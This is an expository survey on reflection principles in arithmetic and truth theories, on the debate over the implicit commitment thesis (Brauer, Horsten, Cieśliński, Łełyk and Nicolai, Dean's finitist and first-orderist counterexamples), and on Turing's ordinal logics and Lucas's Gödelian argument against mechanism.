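Some theories of truth become inconsistent if reflection is repeated far enough. Halbach considers the theory that adds to PA the axioms that truth respects "not", "and" and "for every", where these axioms apply to all sentences, including those about truth. This theory proves no new arithmetical sentences. If one then adds global reflection repeatedly, every finite stage still proves only true arithmetical sentences. But the union of these stages proves every instance of some general statement and also proves that the statement is false, and the next stage is inconsistent. Whether it is safe to keep reflecting thus depends on the truth axioms,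 even when all the arithmetical theorems so far are true.

### Reflecting on the closure

KF doesn't prove its own consistency, by the second incompleteness theorem. So why shouldn't the mathematician reflect on KF as she reflected on PA?

To state global reflection for KF, she would add a new predicate T′ for the truth of all sentences in the language of KF. If she treats T as she treated the predicates of arithmetic, "s is true" is true′ when s is true and false′ when s is not true. Since one of these must hold, every sentence of the form "s is true" now has a definite truth value, including "λ is true". But T was supposed to be a partial predicate, which leaves some sentences unsettled. Feferman's answer is therefore that she has changed the notion she started with, rather than just making explicit something she already accepted.

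She cannot avoid this by using KF's own truth predicate. With the axiom that no sentence is both true and false, KF proves λ and proves that λ is not true, so it refutes the claim that everything KF proves is true.

Another contributor to *Proof "from the book"* sees no reason not to take the closure of the closure, unless one shares Feferman's worry about turning partial predicates into total ones. Kripke hinted at such a hierarchy in 1975. The worry is also hard to reconcile with KF's logic, since KF proves "s is true or s is not true" for every s, and proofs in KF use this freely. Feferman justified this by distinguishing truth as generated by Kripke's rules from the ordinary notion of truth, which supports classical reasoning. But someone who relies on the ordinary notion whenever she reasons in KF already seems to have something like T′.

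She can also reflect on KF without a new predicate. Uniform reflection for KF is a scheme in KF's own language, and it doesn't state that any sentence about truth is determinate. She could restrict it to arithmetical theorems, which are all determinate. Feferman's argument gives no reason to reject these weaker principles.

The same applies to the schematic closure, where one application of uniform reflection would combine the separate proofs of transfinite induction up to each ordinal below Γ0 into a proof of transfinite induction up to Γ0 itself. To stay within the closure, the mathematician needs a reason to trust each proof but not all of them at once, the kind of reason Weaver asked the predicativist for.

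## The implicit commitment thesis and the arguments for it

Turing's and Feferman's constructions show how far a mathematician gets if she keeps adding reflection principles to PA, but they leave open whether she has any reason to add the first one. Many logicians think that she acquired such a reason when she accepted PA, a view that Walter Dean called the implicit commitment thesis. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) quotes Dean's wording, which says that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory "is thereby also committed to accepting various additional statements" that the theory's language can express but its axioms neither prove nor refute. For PA, the simplest example is Con(PA). Dean himself doubts the thesis, because he thinks that some philosophical positions give a good reason to accept a certain theory but no reason to go beyond it.

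Nicolai and Piazza's intermediate position, described in the previous section, amounts to a weaker version of the thesis. On this version, accepting a theory always commits one to a few principles about truth, its "semantic core", but not always to reflection. Since the core lies outside the language of PA and proves no new arithmetical sentences, it fits only a relaxed form of the thesis. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, obtains this form by dropping the requirement that the additional statements belong to the language of the theory. Someone can be committed in this sense without being committed to Con(PA).

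### Accepting and being committed

"Accepting PA" could mean at least four things:

- using PA as an instrument, without believing it
- believing each axiom
- believing that all the axioms hold, under some description of them
- believing that PA is true

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, holds that accepting a theory requires fully believing each axiom and being willing to rely on the theory, for example when designing a bridge. Since PA has infinitely many axioms, this includes a disposition to believe any induction axiom one is shown. Brauer asks for a little more, since the mathematician must also recognise the induction scheme as a scheme and assent to it in full generality. Halbach asks for the most, since the mathematician must be willing to call the theory's sentences true without qualification. An algebraist doesn't accept the axioms of group theory in this way, because they describe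 many different structures. Castaldo and Głowacki, in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that even using a theory instrumentally creates some commitments, though weaker ones.

How much argument the thesis needs depends on what it means to accept PA. If accepting PA means believing that everything it proves is true, the thesis is trivial. If it means believing each axiom when it comes up, there is a gap between accepting PA and accepting any reflection principle, much like the gap between proving every instance G(n) and proving Goodstein's theorem.

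"Committed" is ambiguous too. Feferman wrote of what one "ought to accept", which suggests that refusing would be irrational. Horsten rejects this and argues only that one can come to know reflection principles without having to justify them. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, find both readings in the literature and stay neutral between them. On an intermediate reading, the mathematician must either accept Con(PA) or stop fully accepting PA, and either choice would be rational.

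### Doubting one's own theory

In a passage that Brauer quotes, Halbach reports that many logicians find it odd or even incoherent to accept a theory without believing in its consistency. As an argument for the thesis, this intuition needs two premises:

1. It is incoherent to accept PA while doubting that PA is consistent.
2. If it is incoherent to accept one thing while doubting another, then whoever accepts the first is committed to the second.

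The second premise is the weaker one. An incoherent combination shows only that she must give something up, and she could give up PA. She might also never have considered whether PA is consistent, in which case she neither believes nor doubts that it is.

One argument for the first premise is that an inconsistent theory proves everything, so relying on it would be useless. Brauer has two reservations. First, the shortest proof of a contradiction in a theory may be too long for anyone to write down, and people could then use the theory all their lives without harm. Second, and more importantly, the usefulness of assuming that PA is consistent is a practical reason to assume it, not evidence that it is true.

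Halbach has since come to suspect that the intuition is misleading. He thinks we readily imagine a structure that the theory describes, or assume a theory of truth, then construct an informal soundness proof and forget what we added. With more precarious theories, we are less confident, and it is no longer clear what a soundness proof would require. If he is right, doubting the consistency of PA seems incoherent because of other beliefs we hold, which aren't part of accepting PA.

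The argument delivers consistency at most. The point about useless theories doesn't apply to an unsound but consistent theory such as PA + ¬Con(PA).

### Certainty

Brauer tries to do better with an argument about reasons for doubt. He calls a statement mathematically certain for someone who has no mathematical reason to doubt it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist don't matter here. But if a number has only passed a probabilistic test for being prime, there is still a mathematical reason to doubt that it is prime. For any theory T and sentence φ, the argument runs:

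1. It is certain that if the axioms of T hold and T proves φ, then φ.
2. If a conditional is certain and its antecedent is certain, then its consequent is certain.
3. So if it is certain that the axioms of T hold, it is certain that if T proves φ, then φ.

The conclusion gives local reflection. Brauer supports the second premise by appealing to the role of deduction in reasoning. If we could have grounds to doubt a conclusion without grounds to doubt any of its premises, it would be hard to explain how anyone gains knowledge by inference.

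One might object that "hold" means "are true", so that this is just the familiar soundness proof. Brauer answers that he could state the argument entirely in terms of doubt and certainty. The soundness proof would require the mathematician to have a theory of truth and reason with it. Brauer's argument only describes how her reasons are related, and she doesn't have to be able to state it herself. For Brauer, this is why the commitment is implicit.

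The argument's strength comes mostly from its first premise. Suppose that T has finitely many axioms, so that "the axioms of T hold" is just their conjunction, and that T contains enough arithmetic for Löb's theorem. If T proved the first premise, it would also prove "if T proves φ, then φ", which by Löb's theorem it can do only if it proves φ. So if T cannot prove the conclusion, it cannot prove the first premise either.

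This is harmless for weak theories. Brauer's example of a theory beyond mathematical doubt is Robinson arithmetic, which has a few simple axioms about addition, multiplication and order, and PA proves the first premise for it. If T is PA, however, the axioms have no finite conjunction, so the mathematician needs a truth predicate or something like it even to state that they all hold. Brauer takes it as obvious that there is no plausible scenario in which the axioms are true and a theorem is false. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the natural explanation is that we know the rules of logic preserve truth, which is the kind of additional resource Halbach thinks we forget.

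Brauer's argument applies only to theories that are certain. He shows that a similar argument for ordinary justification would imply that nobody can be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, which seems too strong. The restricted argument still covers interesting cases. For example, someone might be certain of Zermelo's set theory but have doubts about the axiom of replacement, which the standard theory ZFC adds to it. Brauer's argument can make her certain that Zermelo's theory is consistent, whereas the proof of this in ZFC can't.

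He stays neutral about uniform reflection. To be certain of it, she would apparently have to know that every number has a numeral, which seems to require being able to rule out the non-standard models with their infinitely large elements. So the argument doesn't even commit her to Goodstein's theorem, which local reflection does not prove.

### Consistency as a presupposition

Horsten asks how someone could come to know that PA is consistent without proving it. He starts from Crispin Wright's account of cognitive projects, such as finding out the time by looking at one's watch. A presupposition of a project is something one can't doubt without doubting the project. Wright thinks we may rely on a presupposition without justifying it if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would need assumptions that are no more secure. Horsten treats proving things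 in PA as a project and the consistency of PA as one of its presuppositions.

His mathematician believes the axioms of PA, and has good justification for them, but has never asked whether PA is consistent. She then reflects in three stages:

1. She notices that she is disposed to believe every axiom of PA and to follow the rules of logic. By induction on the length of proofs, she concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
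2. She realises that a contradiction in PA would destroy her commitment to it. She can now weaken this commitment or come to believe that PA is consistent.
3. She codes proofs as numbers and shows that the usual arithmetical formula expresses provability in PA. She thereby comes to believe the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

The inductions in the first and last stages are about her dispositions and the coding. They need only theories that prove no new arithmetical sentences, so they don't assume the consistency of PA. The new belief comes in at the second stage. If she fully believes every axiom, it would be irrational to treat a contradiction among them as a real possibility. She still has no argument that PA is consistent, but Horsten claims that she is entitled to believe it and that, if she knew the axioms, she now knows it.

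The weakest step is from being entitled to rely on something to being entitled to believe it. Wright himself does not take this step. Halbach calls it a sleight of hand and says he wouldn't accept it in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof. He points out that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating logical calculi, so we shouldn't take soundness on trust.

One of Horsten's own examples adds to the difficulty. A follower of a guru may notice that he relies on the guru, continue to do so, and come to believe that the guru is reliable. Horsten agrees that the follower isn't entitled to this belief. The mathematician, unlike the follower, has justification for her axioms, but Horsten assumes that this justification doesn't extend to Con(PA). It is hard to see how her justification for the axioms and her continued reliance on them can together give her knowledge that neither gives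 her alone. Horsten answers that she has earned the belief through cognitive work that carried a risk.

Even if the account succeeds, it leaves her free to refuse. Horsten knows mathematicians who, on realising that they rely on the consistency of ZFC, would rather accept ZFC a little more cautiously, and he thinks this is rational. He also limits his claim to consistency, because reaching stronger reflection principles might require a concept of truth that she doesn't yet have.

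### Believability

Cezary Cieśliński, whose account Horsten summarises, introduces a notion between provability and belief. Someone who reflects on her acceptance of a theory K comes to accept a second theory, about which sentences are believable. One of its principles is:

> For every sentence φ, if K proves φ, then φ is believable.

Cieśliński considers the case in which K contains a weak theory of truth, whose axioms only allow one to pass between φ and "φ is true". His argument then has three premises:

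1. Whoever accepts K and reflects on this comes to accept the theory of believability for K.
2. The theory of believability proves that reflection principles for K are believable, including global reflection.
3. Someone who has shown that a sentence is believable is entitled to accept it, unless she has overriding reasons against it.

The second premise may look surprising, because K doesn't prove its own reflection principles. But for each particular text u, K proves "if u is a K-proof of φ, then φ", so all these conditionals are believable. Suppose a generalisation is believable whenever all its instances are. Then "for every u, if u is a K-proof of φ, then φ" is believable too, and this is local reflection for φ. The same reasoning with φ(n) in place of φ gives uniform reflection. But the supposition about generalisations is strong. It resembles the infinitary rule that Halbach found implicit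 in uniform reflection, and a sceptic about reflection will probably reject it.

The mathematician has to use the third premise as a rule, applying it to one sentence at a time after showing that the sentence is believable. If she accepted the general statement "if φ is believable, then φ", she could combine it with the principle displayed above and get local reflection at once, so the argument would be circular. Weaver asked what could justify following such a rule without accepting the corresponding implication. The answer here is that the rule allows for exceptions. She makes the inference only when there is no reason against it, so making it doesn't commit her to an implication that holds without exception.

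Głowacki and Łełyk examine the formal side of this theory and conclude that it does better than its main competitors, praising its versatility and the modesty of its concepts. But Cieśliński also wanted it to support deflationism, the view that the principles for passing between φ and "φ is true" contain all there is to know about truth. These principles are too weak to prove, for example, that a conjunction is true whenever both conjuncts are. If a deflationist may accept reflection for them, she can derive such laws. A well-known objection to deflationism is that if truth is as light as deflationists claim, it shouldn't help to prove anything new about other subjects. Głowacki and Łełyk argue that a generalised version of this objection applies to the believability theory, and that the theory in its present form therefore doesn't show that truth is light. This criticism affects the argument's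 use in supporting deflationism, and leaves open whether the argument establishes a commitment to reflection.

### Two axioms for commitment

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, ask what follows from minimal assumptions about commitment, whatever its source. They write I(T) for the set of implicit commitments of a theory T and assume two axioms about it, which refer to a very weak theory of arithmetic:

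- **Invariance.** If the weak theory proves that a certain fast algorithm turns every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, then I(T′) contains I(T).
- **Reflection.** If the weak theory proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every number n, then "for every x, φ(x)" belongs to I(T).

"Fast" means the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Neither axiom has much effect by itself. Invariance holds if the commitments of each theory are just its own theorems. Reflection alone yields nothing new for theories like PA, whose infinitely many axioms come from schemes such as induction.

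Invariance and Reflection together imply that I(T) contains uniform reflection for T. For any formula φ(x), T proves every sentence of the form "if u is a T-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", for particular u and n, by checking whether u is such a proof. Let T′ be T with all these sentences added as axioms. By Reflection, I(T′) contains the generalisation "for every u and x, if u is a T-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)", which is equivalent to uniform reflection for φ. But the new axioms are theorems of T, and a fast algorithm can replace each of them by its proof in T. The weak theory can verify this, so by Invariance I(T) contains I(T′), and therefore uniform reflection for φ.

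The axioms imply nothing stronger, because both of them hold if I(T) consists of everything that T + RFN(T) proves.

A sceptic should resist the combination of Reflection and Invariance. Reflection is most plausible when φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are axioms because the mathematician sees a general reason for them, as she does with induction. But the added axioms of T′ are there because T can prove each of them by checking a particular text. Invariance then treats the commitments of this artificial theory as commitments of T. Together, the two axioms turn the ability to prove every instance into a commitment to the generalisation. Someone who accepts PA and doubts uniform reflection rejects this step.

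One argument for Invariance is that it would be odd if someone could get rid of a commitment by listing her axioms differently, when even a very weak theory proves that the lists are equivalent. Invariance also requires such a proof, so it does not apply merely because two theories have the same axioms. The theory PA′, whose consistency implies Goldbach's conjecture, has the same axioms as PA if the conjecture is true. But as long as nobody has proved the conjecture in the weak theory, Invariance gives no reason to count the commitments of PA′ as commitments of PA. Brauer and Horsten also avoid attributing these commitments to PA, by requiring that the formula for provability reproduce the description under which the mathematician accepts her axioms.

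To extend the axioms to theories in other languages, Łełyk and Nicolai count T among the theories covered by T′ only if there are translations in both directions that leave the natural numbers unchanged, and translating the concepts of T′ into the language of T and back recovers the original concepts. They consider requiring only a translation that turns the theorems of T into theorems of T′, but there is such a translation of PA + ¬Con(PA) into PA. The commitments of PA + ¬Con(PA) are inconsistent, because they include uniform reflection for a theory that proves its own inconsistency, so PA would have inconsistent commitments too. With the stronger requirement and a matching version of the Reflection axiom, they again derive uniform reflection, restricted to numbers.

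### Reflecting again

Someone who accepts PA with a reflection principle added has a new theory, and one can ask whether the same argument applies to it. The arguments differ in this respect, as well as in the principle they deliver at the first step:

| Argument | Principle delivered | Applies to the extended theory? | Applies at limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence of doubt | Con(T) | Yes, if she accepts the extension as fully as T | Only if she accepts the union as one theory |
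| Brauer: certainty | Rfn(T) | Yes | Only if she is certain of the union under one description |
| Horsten: presupposition | Con(T) | Unclear, since she is entitled to the new axiom but has not justified it | Unclear for the same reason |
| Cieśliński: believability | Global reflection, if T has a suitable truth predicate | Yes, unless there are overriding reasons against it | Only with a theory of believability for the union |
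| Łełyk and Nicolai: two axioms | RFN(T) | Yes | Yes, by the definition of the limit stages; proved below ω² |

Brauer says that if T is certain, so is T with local reflection added, and so is the next extension. He concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that any particular computable list of axioms captures exactly the mathematically certain statements. Anyone who was could also be certain that the list is consistent, which the list doesn't prove.

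In Horsten's account, the mathematician begins with axioms she has justified. After one round she has Con(PA), which she is entitled to believe but hasn't justified. She can repeat the process from PA + Con(PA) only if entitlement is as good a starting point as justification, and Horsten doesn't argue that it is.

Limits raise a problem even for arguments that repeat without difficulty. The mathematician may be committed to each of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, but to reflect on T(ω) she has to accept all of them together, under a single description, and for this she needs to see that the step from one stage to the next always works. Brauer could say that at the finite stages she need not be able to state his argument, but at ω she has to understand it or something like it and be certain of its premises about doubt and deduction. These premises are philosophical, so even if she accepts them,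 it isn't clear that T(ω) is mathematically certain for her.

Only Łełyk and Nicolai treat limits formally. At each stage of their progression, a theory describes what the mathematician is committed to so far and uses the two axioms as rules to derive further commitments. At a limit, the theory also has an axiom stating that she is committed to everything from the earlier stages. They prove that this yields uniform reflection iterated up to each ordinal below ω², and conjecture that the iteration reaches at least ω^ω. They motivate the limit axiom by the idea that someone who sees that the whole process is legitimate should be able to continue it through limits. This is reasonable, but it is an additional assumption about her that is built into the definition. They also fix a notation system in advance, and leave open what happens if she has to justify each ordinal before using it.

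Halbach raises a more basic worry, which he calls the overthinking objection. If commitments iterate, someone who accepts a reasonable theory may thereby be committed to a contradiction. One of his examples is the theory of truth described in the previous section, which becomes inconsistent just after ω rounds of reflection. Another is a theory with infinitely many truth predicates, T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, each of which applies to sentences that contain only truth predicates with larger indices. All the arithmetical theorems of this theory are true, but a single round of uniform reflection makes it inconsistent.

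This doesn't threaten the progression that starts from PA, since every stage of it is sound if PA is, but it does threaten the thesis as a general claim about theories. Dean restricts the thesis to ω-consistent theories, which never prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on while also proving that φ(x) fails for some x. Halbach objects that someone must be able to tell whether her theory meets this condition in order to make her commitments explicit. But she could hardly establish that her theory is ω-consistent without first establishing that it is consistent, and the thesis was supposed to give her at least that. Halbach would rather drop the restriction and accept that the commitments of a theory like PA + ¬Con(PA) are inconsistent. He is still looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent only after many rounds of local or uniform reflection.

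## Foundational positions that accept a theory and nothing beyond it

Walter Dean's doubts about the implicit commitment thesis come from actual positions in the philosophy of mathematics. He calls a theory epistemically stable if someone can have a coherent reason for accepting it that doesn't oblige them to accept anything it doesn't prove. If PA is epistemically stable, someone can accept it without being obliged to accept Con(PA), let alone a reflection principle, and the thesis would be false for PA.

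Colclough observes that this definition is nearly the negation of the thesis, so Dean's argument depends on his examples. If the examples work, they count against every version of the thesis from the previous section. As Brauer notes, Dean assumes nothing about where our warrant for reflection principles is supposed to come from, so a stable position is as much a problem for versions that appeal to Horsten's entitlement as for those that appeal to certainty.

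Dean's examples are Tait's finitism and Daniel Isaacson's view of PA. Nicolai and Piazza add Edward Nelson's strict finitism.

### Tait's finitist

On Tait's account, a finitist thinks of a number as a finite sequence, and her basic operation is to make a sequence one element longer. She can also repeat an operation a given number of times. Repeating the successor step gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and repeating multiplication gives exponentiation. The general pattern is primitive recursion. If she already has functions g and h, she obtains a new function f from two equations:

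> f(0, y) = g(y) and f(x+1, y) = h(x, y, f(x, y)).

PRA has such equations for every function built in this way, and induction for quantifier-free formulas. Tait holds that a finitist can construct no other functions. He compares this claim to Church's thesis, which identifies the intuitively computable functions with those that a program can compute. He thinks any plausible candidate for another finitist function will turn out to be either not finitist or primitive recursive.

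Uniform reflection would take the finitist far beyond PRA. Uniform reflection for EA, which is weaker than PRA, already yields every induction axiom of PA. These include induction for Σ_2 formulas, which is enough to define the Ackermann function, a computable function that grows faster than any primitive recursive function. If accepting PRA committed the finitist to uniform reflection, she would have to accept a function that, according to Tait, no finitist can construct.

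To see why she can refuse, consider the usual soundness proof, applied to PRA:

1. Every axiom of PRA is true.
2. The rules of inference preserve truth.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PRA is true.
4. So if PRA proves φ, then φ.

The finitist rejects the first line. Given any particular g and h, she sees how to compute f and accepts its two equations. But the first line covers all such equations together, and the reason for believing it is that primitive recursion produces a function from any functions g and h. Tait, quoted by Brauer, writes that the finitist "cannot even formulate this since it involves the notion of function". She has particular functions, each with its own construction, but no general concept of function.

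Assigning a number to each primitive recursive definition doesn't help the finitist state that all the equations are true. She would still need a function U such that U(e, x) is the value at x of the function with code e, and U isn't primitive recursive. If it were, the function that takes x to U(x, x) + 1 would be primitive recursive too and would have some code e, and then U(e, e) would equal U(e, e) + 1. So on Tait's account U is not a finitist function.

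This does not hamper the finitist when she does mathematics. A particular proof in PRA mentions only finitely many functions, so she can check it line by line and accept its conclusion. She thus has an answer to Weaver's question about following a rule without accepting the general principle behind it, because she lacks the concept needed to state that principle.

This answer covers less than it seems to, however, because a reflection axiom for a particular equation φ(x) doesn't mention functions in general. It amounts to "if u is a PRA-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)", which is a quantifier-free statement about u and x. Brauer makes a similar point about reflection for Robinson arithmetic. Con(PRA) is of the same kind. The finitist understands these statements and can verify them for any numbers she is given. She lacks only a finitist proof that they hold for all numbers, since the usual proof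 depends on the first line.

### Isaacson's view of Peano arithmetic

Isaacson holds that PA proves exactly the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers, either directly or by way of other such truths. He supports this partly with mathematical results that suggest PA is a natural place to stop. If induction applies to every set of numbers, the axioms describe only one structure. PA is also equivalent, through translations in both directions, to a natural theory of the finite sets whose members, members of members and so on are all finite.

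He then has to explain the truths that PA cannot prove, such as γ and Goodstein's theorem. He agrees that they are true and use only arithmetical vocabulary, but thinks we need hidden, non-arithmetical concepts to recognise their truth. For γ, we have to understand that it expresses its own unprovability in PA, and to see that PA is consistent. For Goodstein's theorem, we need infinitary concepts. If he accepted uniform reflection for PA, he would also have to accept Goodstein's theorem and transfinite induction up to ε0.

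Someone who holds this view, called a first-orderist in the literature, can accept every line of the soundness proof for PA and may also believe Con(PA). She denies only that her reasons for accepting PA are enough to justify Con(PA). Colclough stresses that the justification has to come from somewhere else.

The boundary is hard to draw, though, because PA proves some theorems that also seem to involve ordinals or the concept of proof, namely transfinite induction up to each tower ω_k and the consistency of each of PA's finitely axiomatised parts. *A defense of Isaacson's thesis* (Dopico 2024) raises this challenge and argues that the thesis survives it. One possible answer is that someone can follow a PA-proof of such a theorem without knowing what the theorem codes, whereas Con(PA) has no PA-proof. But if a truth is arithmetical because it has a PA-proof, then the claim that PA proves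 all the arithmetical truths is trivial.

### Nelson and exponentiation

Nelson doubts that exponentiation is total, meaning that 2^n exists for every number n. According to a summary that Nicolai and Piazza cite, his basic argument is that the recursion defining exponentiation takes about 2^n steps to compute 2^n, so it is circular to assume that the recursion always ends.

One of Samuel Buss's theories meets Nelson's standards. It has finitely many axioms, the functions it can prove total are those computable in polynomial time, and it is consistent with the claim that exponentiation is not total.

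A follower of Nelson cannot accept uniform reflection even for pure logic, which is the scheme "for every x, if logic alone proves φ(x), then φ(x)". A preprint of Nicolai and Piazza's paper, *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, sketches a proof that adding this scheme to Buss's theory yields all of PA.

The corresponding argument for EA in the first section used a proof of φ(n) that applies the induction step n times. Buss's theory cannot prove that such a proof exists for every n, because the number of steps is exponential in the number of binary digits of n. A method due to Robert Solovay avoids this problem. If φ holds of 0, and of x+1 whenever it holds of x, one can construct a formula J(x) that implies φ(x), holds of 0 and 1, and holds of the sum and product of any two numbers of which it holds. One then proves J(n), and hence φ(n), by building up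 n from its binary digits through doubling and adding 1. If n has a thousand binary digits, this takes a few thousand steps rather than about 2^1000.

Buss's theory can prove that these shorter proofs exist for every n. Since the theory has finitely many axioms, one can write them into the formula as an assumption, so that the proofs use only logic. Reflection then gives J(x), and therefore φ(x), for every x. This is the induction axiom for φ. Together, the induction axioms imply that exponentiation is total.

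### Brauer's reply

Brauer agrees that Tait's finitist has no commitment to reflection for PRA, but he denies that she is a counterexample. His version of the thesis applies only to someone who accepts a theory under a fixed description of its axioms. The finitist accepts each axiom of PRA, but there is no description under which she accepts them all, so in the relevant sense she doesn't accept PRA. Brauer needs this condition anyway to deal with theories that have several descriptions, so it isn't an ad hoc exception.

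Brauer also concedes to Isaacson that a very intelligent animal might understand the numbers well enough to accept PA and reason from its axioms without having any general concept of proof. Such an animal would have no commitment to local reflection for PA. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to those who have the concept of proof, which he notes thousands of undergraduates acquire every year. For them, the reply defends the commitment to local reflection, including consistency, but not to uniform reflection.

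Brauer doesn't discuss Nelson, and neither reply fits that case. A follower of Nelson can write down all the axioms of Buss's theory, and she knows what a proof is. If she is certain of the axioms, she is committed to local reflection, but this commits her to less than uniform reflection would. By the first section's argument for PA, everything local reflection adds follows from true Π_1 sentences, and these do not prove that exponentiation is total. She would have to accept the consistency of her theory, and so of Robinson arithmetic, but she could still doubt that exponentiation is total. Likewise, local reflection would not require Tait's finitist to accept that the Ackermann function is total. The most alarming consequences in Dean's argument come from uniform reflection, which Brauer doesn't defend.

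### A fixed core of commitments

Nicolai and Piazza propose their semantic core because they think that not all commitments can depend on one's reasons for accepting a theory. Someone who embraced whatever one can interpret in PA would also have to accept ¬Con(PA), for example. The core adds a truth predicate for the sentences of the theory, with these principles:

- Truth respects the logical structure of sentences.
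- Every non-logical axiom of the theory is true.

The core proves that the axioms are true and that modus ponens preserves truth, which are the first two lines of the soundness proof. It does not provide the third line, an induction about truth, because the truth predicate may not occur in induction axioms. Graham Leigh proved that if the original theory contains EA, the core proves no new sentences in that theory's language. It therefore proves no reflection principle for the theory, nor even its consistency. Buss's theory does not contain EA, and Nicolai and Piazza only conjecture the corresponding result for it.

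The restriction on induction matters especially for weak theories. "φ(x) is true" is a simple formula however many quantifiers φ contains, because those quantifiers appear only in the code for φ. If induction axioms for simple formulas could contain the truth predicate, then even the principle that φ(x) is true if and only if φ(x) would be enough to derive induction for every φ. Nicolai and Piazza defend the restriction by arguing that induction expresses a fact about numbers, which is not part of what "true" means. What one accepts beyond the core can then vary. Isaacson accepts nothing more, while Feferman, who reads induction as open-ended, accepts more, including all the induction about truth that KF uses.

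This proposal suits the first-orderist better than the finitist. Tait's finitist could not formulate the line "Every axiom of PRA is true" in the soundness proof. Leigh's theorem guarantees that the core would give her no new equations, but that does not remove the difficulty, because she stopped at PRA for lack of a concept. On Tait's account, someone who understands the core for PRA already understands more than a finitist does.

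### Choosing between truth axioms

Colclough concedes that one probably can't reconcile Dean's notion of stability with the original thesis, so he weakens stability as well as the thesis. A theory is stable in his sense if there is a reason for accepting it that carries no obligation to accept further sentences in the theory's own language. This is compatible with his relaxed thesis, which allows commitments in new vocabulary, whenever the new principles prove nothing new in the old language. For PA there are several possibilities, and the table shows which of them prove new arithmetical sentences:

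| Axioms for truth | Truth not in induction | Truth in induction |
|---|---|---|
| φ(x) is true if and only if φ(x), for each formula φ | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| The same, and every axiom of PA is true | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Truth respects logical structure | Nothing new | Con(PA) and more |
| The same, and every axiom of PA is true | Nothing new | Con(PA) and more |

The semantic core is in the last row, without truth in induction. The second row, with truth in induction, is Colclough's own theorem. There is a simple way to see that it holds. Any one proof uses the principle "φ(x) is true if and only if φ(x)" only for formulas up to some complexity n, and PA can define truth for sentences up to that complexity. If we replace "x is true" in the proof with "x is true in this sense, or x is a sentence of complexity greater than n", all the assumptions about truth become theorems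 of PA, and so does the conclusion.

The first-orderist can thus have truth that respects logical structure or truth in induction, but not both. Colclough finds nothing in her position that favours one over the other. Asked whether accepting PA commits her to either, she would presumably say no, though she might have other grounds for both. He therefore argues that a core that always includes the structural axioms is too strong. If any commitments are fixed, they are the principles in the second row without truth in induction.

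This makes the thesis easier to defend but leaves out what made it interesting. The first-orderist can't prove Con(PA) with any of the principles that fit Colclough's notion of stability, so those principles don't take her to the next stage of a progression.

### The cost of refusing

The finitist can coherently refuse the first step without doubting that PRA is consistent, because she may have no general view about it. But she cannot say which theory she accepts. "She accepts exactly what PRA proves" is Tait's description of her from outside, and she would need the general notion of function to understand it. She would then also understand the first line of the soundness proof, and would need some other reason to stop. So someone who has understood Tait can't appeal to the finitist's limitation to justify refusing the first step.

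*A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) uses the two axioms about commitment from the previous section against Dean, and it allows no exceptions like the finitist's. But the finitist should reject the axiom that leads from a list of instances to a generalisation, since her whole position depends on distinguishing the two.

The first-orderist gives up less, because she refuses only a claim about where her justification comes from. She already needs the concept of provability in PA to state that PA is complete for finite mathematics, so Brauer's restricted thesis applies to her. She can add reflection principles like anyone else, though she regards the first one as a step outside arithmetic.

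A follower of Nelson can survey her axioms and knows what a proof is, so she needs a different reason. She has to distrust generalisations over all formal proofs, even proofs in pure logic, while still accepting each proof she can actually write down. This is coherent, but it means she can't endorse her own logic in general terms. A mathematician who accepts PA in the ordinary way, and would apply induction to any property of numbers she understands, shares neither this distrust nor the finitist's lack of concepts, so she would need some other reason to refuse.

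## Whether a person can outrun every machine by reflecting

A mathematician with no reason to refuse can accept a reflection principle for PA, then one for the extended theory, and so on with no fixed end. A program that lists theorems seems unable to do this. It corresponds to a single theory with a computable list of axioms, and if that theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it doesn't prove its own consistency. Some philosophers have concluded that no machine can do everything the mathematician can. Their critics reply that a machine can reflect too, so the question is how far into the ordinals each can go.

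### Intuition and ingenuity

In his 1939 paper, Turing divides mathematical reasoning into two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgments without conscious reasoning, such as the judgment that every positive integer has a unique factorization into primes. Ingenuity consists of arranging propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. A proof of unique factorization still depends on intuitive judgments, but they are less open to criticism than the original one. Turing leaves out the ability to distinguish interesting topics from others, although he calls it the most important faculty.

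Before Gödel, some people hoped that a finite list of formal rules could replace all the intuitive judgments of mathematics. Turing instead tried to eliminate ingenuity. A machine can list every proof in a formal system, so anyone with enough patience can find a proof without being clever. In an ordinal logic, a person needs intuition only to recognise that a formula represents an ordinal.

Turing wanted an ordinal logic to show clearly where it uses intuition and to strain intuition as little as possible. He also wanted it to be beyond reasonable doubt that the results are correct whenever the intuitive steps are. The logic he had built on Gödel's system P did not meet this last requirement, because he wasn't certain that all of P's theorems about numbers are true. He added that one may not judge an intuitive step by whether the final result is correct. His completeness theorem shows why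 the strain on intuition matters, since recognising that one of its artificial notations is valid is as hard as recognising that the theorem one wants to prove is true.

Turing doesn't claim here that people can do more than machines. He writes that intuitive judgments are often, but by no means always, correct. No program can recognise all the formulas that represent ordinals without making mistakes, but it doesn't follow that a person can. A program might recognise every such formula that any person ever will.

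### Lucas's argument and Good's reply

In *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas made the stronger claim that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He argued that any machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so if it is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence like γ that it cannot produce as true but that we can see is true.

In his later *Retrospect* on the paper, Lucas explains why he didn't use Turing's theorem about the limits of computation, which is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. According to the *Retrospect*'s abstract, Turing's theorem suggests that there is something no computer can do, but not that a human mind can do it. Lucas's argument therefore depends on whether we can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

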